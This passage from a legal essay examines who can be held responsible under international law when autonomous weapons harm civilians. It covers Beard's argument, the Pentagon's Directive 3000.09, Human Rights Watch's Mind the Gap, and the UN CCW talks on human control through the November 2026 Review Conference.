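- Semi-autonomous weapons could attack targets that an operator had selected. If they were on an unmanned platform and lost their radio link, they could not go on to select new ones.
- Supervised autonomous weapons could defend manned bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that were very fast or came in large numbers, but could not select humans as targets.
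- Autonomous weapons could use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic jamming, against equipment.

The Phalanx fits the defensive category, but the farmland robot fits none of the categories because it hunts people without supervision. It would therefore have needed special approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's line was thus close to Beard's, although officials could approve a weapon that crossed it.

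Some of the directive's lesser-known provisions also apply to the example. A weapon had to complete its attacks within the time its commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask for human input. Testers had to look for unexpected behaviour in complex environments. The armed services had to train operators in the system's limits and certify that they had done so. If testers had found the problem with spades, an officer who had received that training could not easily claim ignorance of it. These provisions would shrink the gap in individual liability by making sure that warnings reach the people who release the weapon.

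Beard also considered whether a rule requiring human judgment might be forming in customary law. A customary rule requires that states generally follow a practice and do so because they believe the law requires it. The directive is weak evidence of both the practice and the belief. In 2012 it was the policy of a single country, and the Department of Defense presented human judgment as "DoD policy" and dealt with compliance with the law of war in a separate paragraph.

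The directive's waiver clause suggests that the Department of Defense did not think the law itself required human judgment. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive the requirements of the senior review, except for the legal review. The check that a weapon's design allowed for appropriate human judgment was among those that could be waived, which would have been odd if the Department had thought the law demanded it. The directive's general policy on human judgment still applied, however, so a waiver would not clearly have permitted a weapon that operated without human judgment.

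The directive also never defined "appropriate". The word could mean that a person must judge each attack, or that a careful decision at launch is enough. Beard needed something close to the stricter reading for weapons that roam among civilians, whereas Schmitt and Thurnher could accept the looser one. The Department of Defense replaced the 2012 text with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and an unnamed official quoted by the department called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Ten years of consistent policy in one country is better evidence of practice than a single document, but it does not show that the country regards the policy as a legal duty.

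### Attribution or breach

Beard wrote of problems in "assigning responsibility to states", which could mean difficulty in attributing an act to a state or in showing that the act breached the state's obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under these rules, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

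Attribution is easy in the farmland case. Under the Commission's articles, a state's armed forces are among its organs, and their conduct counts as the state's own, even when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it is a party to the Hague Convention of 1907, which contains the same rule. The rule applies even though a robot is not a person, because the officer who released it is a member of the armed forces. A state is responsible for the shells its soldiers fire for the same reason.

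Some cases are harder, such as when an enemy hacks the weapon and turns it on a town, or when an armed group captures it. They are harder because outsiders have taken control of the weapon, and a stolen tank would raise the same difficulty.

The 1988 destruction of the Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes shows how little attribution may matter in practice. The two governments disputed whether the attack was wrongful, but no one doubted that it was an act of the United States. No member of the crew stood trial. In 1996 the United States settled the case Iran had brought before the International Court of Justice and agreed to compensate the victims' families, without admitting legal liability.

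The problem Beard identified is therefore how to establish a breach. The Commission's articles contain no general requirement of fault, but they do not make states liable for every bad result. Whether fault matters depends on the obligation, and the rules on proportionality and precautions require only what is reasonable. If the officer and everyone else took reasonable care, the state in Iran's position in the farmland case would struggle to say which rule the other state had broken.

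It would have some arguments that a prosecutor lacks. A criminal court must find guilty knowledge in one person's mind, but a court judging the state could probably combine what several of the state's organs did and knew. Suppose a testing office knew that the robot confused spades with rifles, the intelligence staff knew that farmers were returning to the fields, and neither told the officer. No one was reckless, but the state as a whole failed to take feasible precautions. Many of the cases in which blame is divided among too many people for a conviction would be of this kind, and the state could still be held responsible in them.

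In the remaining case, no one in the government knew of any problem. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one. The robot's cameras recorded six people digging a ditch, and a human watching the video would have recognised them as farmers, but no one was watching. The state broke the rule if what the robot's sensors record counts as apparent to the state, but not if the facts must be apparent to a person.

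The answer depends on the role of the reasonable commander. A court could use the reasonable commander only as a standard, asking whether a reasonable person with the robot's information would have fired. It could then hold the state to that standard whether a soldier or a machine made the choice, and the difficulty would mostly disappear. Beard gave the reasonable commander a larger role because he thought the law requires a human being to make the decision. The Protocol's wording partly supports him, since it addresses its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". But the officer did plan the attack, so the phrase does not settle how specific a human decision has to be.

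If Beard is right about this, the consequence for the state is more severe than he suggests when he writes of difficulty. If a state must keep human judgment in decisions on distinction and proportionality, it would breach that duty by releasing a weapon that made those decisions alone. The breach would occur when the officer sent the robot into the fields, so a court would not need to ask whether the robot's mistake was reasonable or what anyone knew about spades.

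## Human Rights Watch's 2015 report and the UN talks on human control, to 2026

Beard thought it would be hard to hold a state responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. The following year, Bonnie Docherty took the opposite view in Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015). She wrote that responsibility "could be assigned relatively easily to the user state" and that the difficulty was in holding any person or company responsible. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic issued the report that April and planned to distribute it at a CCW meeting of experts in Geneva (Human Rights Watch, 2015).

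### Criminal trials

Docherty wrote that a robot that fires on surrendering soldiers performs a criminal act but does not commit a crime, because a crime also requires mens rea, which a robot cannot have. She argued that the person who released the robot would be directly responsible only if they intended a crime, such as killing civilians. She thought this held whether a court treated the robot as a soldier under command or as a weapon in an operator's hands, because in either case the human would probably not have foreseen the attack. Even after a deliberate crime, the operator and the programmers could each blame the other for the robot's instructions.

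This standard is stricter than that of Beard, who accepted that recklessness can be enough for a war crime. An officer who releases the robot despite a damning test report could be convicted under Beard's account, but probably not under Docherty's. Her standard is close to the International Criminal Court's, but it is too strict as a general account of war crimes, because the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for some of them.

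Docherty found four obstacles to command responsibility:

- The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a robot cannot commit one.
- The commander must have known of the crime or had reason to know of it, which is difficult if the robot's behaviour is hard to predict.
- The commander must have failed to prevent or punish the crime. No one can punish a robot, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it.
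- The commander must have had effective control, which a lost radio link or a programming error could remove.

The last two overlap, since the tribunals define effective control as the ability to prevent or punish. Docherty conceded in a footnote that a commander can always prevent the act by not deploying the robot, but argued that holding it back when no crime was foreseeable would defeat the purpose of having it.

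Docherty and Beard both relied on the requirement that a subordinate commit a crime, but they had different subordinates in mind. Docherty treated the robot as the subordinate and the officer who releases it as the commander. Beard looked for a crime by a human subordinate, such as the officer serving under the colonel. His version better fits the doctrine, which was made for human subordinates, and it allows for a conviction that Docherty's analysis leaves out. If the officer was reckless enough to be guilty, a colonel who knew and did nothing could be guilty too.

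Docherty's discussion of knowledge goes further than her 2012 report. She asked whether an unlawful killing by one robot would put commanders on notice about every robot with the same software, and whether a robot's mistaking a civilian for a fighter would alert them that it might also misjudge proportionality. She thought the gap would be worst before any such warning. A court can try a soldier who murders a civilian even if no commander foresaw it, but if a robot does the same, there may be no one to try, and it could kill repeatedly before a commander has a duty to stop it. The length of that period would depend partly on how quickly armed forces investigate incidents and share their findings.

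### Claims for compensation

Docherty then asked whether victims could sue. She focused on the United States because its courts are relatively welcoming to plaintiffs and its companies were among the leaders in the technology. She thought that if victims could not win there, they were unlikely to win elsewhere.

The US government has given up its immunity from many civil claims, but keeps it for policy choices, wartime combat and claims that arise abroad. A strike by an autonomous weapon overseas could fall under all three exceptions. Military contractors have similar protection if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not conceal a known danger. Courts have also protected contractors from claims over wartime combat.

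One of Docherty's examples was the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. The heirs of the dead sued in American courts, but immunity defeated their claims against both the government and the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon. The United States later agreed to compensate the victims' families when it settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice. The settlement did not require anyone to identify a guilty sailor, but the families needed a government willing to take up their case, and people injured by their own government's robots would not have one.

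Even without immunity, product liability would be difficult to use. When a car's brakes fail, a court can infer a defect, because properly made brakes do not fail. It cannot infer one when a weapon kills civilians, because IHL permits some civilian deaths and the weapon may have worked as intended. Victims could argue instead that the design was defective, but they would need expensive experts to compare it with safer designs, and there might be few of those for a new kind of weapon. A court might also decide that the proper defendant was the military buyer who set the specifications.

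A no-fault scheme would avoid these problems by paying anyone who could prove harm, as the United States does for some vaccine injuries. Docherty doubted that many governments would accept one. Her deeper objection was that compensation does not condemn anyone and does little to deter future unlawful killings.

That objection explains how Docherty could briefly concede state responsibility and still speak of an accountability gap. She wanted someone punished, and the usual consequence of state responsibility is reparation. Beard cared more about whether the state could be held to its obligations. Docherty said she would discuss state responsibility in her chapters on criminal and civil law, but there she mainly discussed whether victims could sue a government in domestic courts. She did not explain how an injured state would prove a breach. If by "relatively easily" she meant attribution,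 she was right, but Beard's difficulty with breach remains.

### A ban or limits on use

Docherty repeated her 2012 call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Schmitt had defended limited uses, observing that "[n]ot every battlespace contains civilians", so she had to explain why states should not simply restrict the weapons to areas without civilians.

She answered that such limits would not last. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and before a 2008 treaty banned them, their defenders often said that armed forces could lawfully use them against an isolated military target in the desert. Even generally responsible armed forces went on to use them widely in populated areas. Docherty expected armed forces to do the same with autonomous weapons in desperate battles. She also feared that repressive governments and armed groups would ignore the limits or reprogram the machines.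 Under restrictions, monitors would have to examine every use and argue about what counts as a populated area, but under a ban any use would be a violation.

This objection also applies to Beard, who would have allowed the robot in an uninhabited desert but not in the farmland. The history of cluster munitions is good evidence that armies stretch such permissions. It is weaker evidence about weapons that cannot easily be moved to a new setting, such as the ship-mounted Phalanx, which Docherty described as a precursor to fully autonomous weapons.

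Her ban would also leave some arguments about use. She defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without "meaningful human control". The same robot might be under such control on a ten-minute mission against tanks its operator had just seen, but not on a day-long search. Inspectors would have to ask how an army was using the robot, which is much the same question Beard's approach requires.

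### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in a paper on British policy that called for such control over individual attacks. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the idea for the group in 2016, starting from two cases they thought most people would reject: a machine that used force with no human control, and a person who pressed a fire button whenever a computer prompted them, without understanding the situation. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude the second case, but it left open how much more a person must do. That vagueness probably helped the phrase spread, because states could support it before they agreed on what it meant.

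American diplomats preferred the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" to "control". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, they pointed out that someone might control every part of a weapon and still exercise little judgment, by reflexively approving each strike it recommended. Article 36 also objected to this kind of approval, but it and the United States differed more over what happens after launch. "Control" suggests that someone can still supervise or stop the weapon, while a commander can exercise judgment beforehand and rely on the machine to carry out the decision.

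Beard's position is closer to the American phrase. He wanted a decision by a reasonable person and accepted that it could be made before launch if it settled nearly everything that distinction and proportionality require. But he thought the law required human judgment, whereas the Pentagon presented it as policy. He would therefore reach much the same conclusion as supporters of meaningful human control about a weapon that searches for human targets among civilians.

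When the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023, it kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still did not define "appropriate". The revision added a working group to advise the officials who review autonomous weapons, and it required designs to be consistent with the department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence. It also widened the exemptions from senior review to cover supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles and vessels against equipment, such as incoming drones. The robot in the farmland example would still need that review. The waiver for urgent military need remains, so the revision does little to strengthen Beard's case for a customary rule.

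### What states agreed about responsibility

States held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2019 the CCW parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. One requires humans to retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Another calls for accountability under international law, including through a responsible chain of human command. These principles do not specify which person should be held responsible.

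In its *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), the GGE on LAWS concluded that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including any that involve these weapons. This confirms the general rule but does not answer Beard's question, because the rule applies only once someone has shown that the state acted wrongfully.

In 2023 states asked the group to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The experts spent 30 days in formal meetings over the next three years, working from a draft that their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. By March 2026 the draft's section on accountability again ruled out transferring responsibility to machines and referred to a chain of human command and control. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaign coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded,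 welcomed the first point and told the meeting that accountability was possible only with meaningful human control. That is true in some cases but not all, since a commander who deliberately sends an uncontrollable weapon into a crowd is easy to hold accountable. It is harder to hold anyone accountable when everyone in the chain of command was careful.

The talks did not settle on the word "meaningful". In January, one delegation wanted to prohibit systems that did not allow either meaningful human control or context-appropriate human judgement and control, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Presenting it to diplomats the next week, In den Bosch described a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, according to the United Nations' *Seventh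 Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The Red Cross kept the older phrase that November, when it called on states to preserve meaningful human control in the title of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Hours before the experts adopted their final report, the chair explained what they meant by a "specific group of targets", according to the United Nations transcript. The people planning or carrying out the attack must have chosen the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they choose only a class of target and the system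 decides which objects within it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous.

Beard's continuum depends on a similar distinction, but he used it to ask whether a particular attack was lawful. The experts used theirs to decide which weapons their text covers, and the resulting definition does not answer Beard's question.

Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct control. It added that by accepting the word "must" in the text it was not acknowledging settled rules of customary law. The statement weakens any claim that the consensus shows a new customary rule. It weakens Beard's main argument less, because he thought the existing rules on distinction and proportionality already required human judgment, so no new standard would be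 necessary.

Russia also called human control important for complying with IHL, but told the preparatory meeting that each state should choose what form that control takes. A state that holds this view can endorse human control and still consider a general decision at launch sufficient.

### Whether Beard influenced the wording

The phrase "control and human judgment" resembles Beard's central requirement, but this is weak evidence that he influenced it. The Pentagon had made human judgment its policy before his article appeared, and American diplomats brought that language to the talks. Türkiye's statement on the phrase referred to treaties and customary law but not to any scholar.

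Citations would be better evidence of Beard's influence. A state might cite his article in a working paper to support a legal position, a campaign group might cite it to persuade delegates, and another scholar might cite it only to disagree. Docherty's *Mind the Gap*, which was aimed at delegates, has 111 footnotes that cite Sparrow, Heyns, Schmitt, and Anderson and Waxman, but not Beard. The similarities between his argument and Docherty's therefore cannot be taken as a sign that she drew on his article. States, the Red Cross or later scholars may still have used it, but his influence on the talks remains unproven.

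### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The conference works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. It ended with a pledge to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether they would be binding.

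In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes how the wording changed through the final night. Supporters of a treaty had begun the week by proposing to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. They retreated first to an instrument with binding and non-binding parts and then, at about 2 a.m., to an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks.

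Some observers and former military officers told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a separate process. Russia and the United States could not veto a treaty made that way, but it would not bind them unless they joined. A court judging attacks by their forces would still have to apply existing law, and how much human judgment that law requires is disputed.
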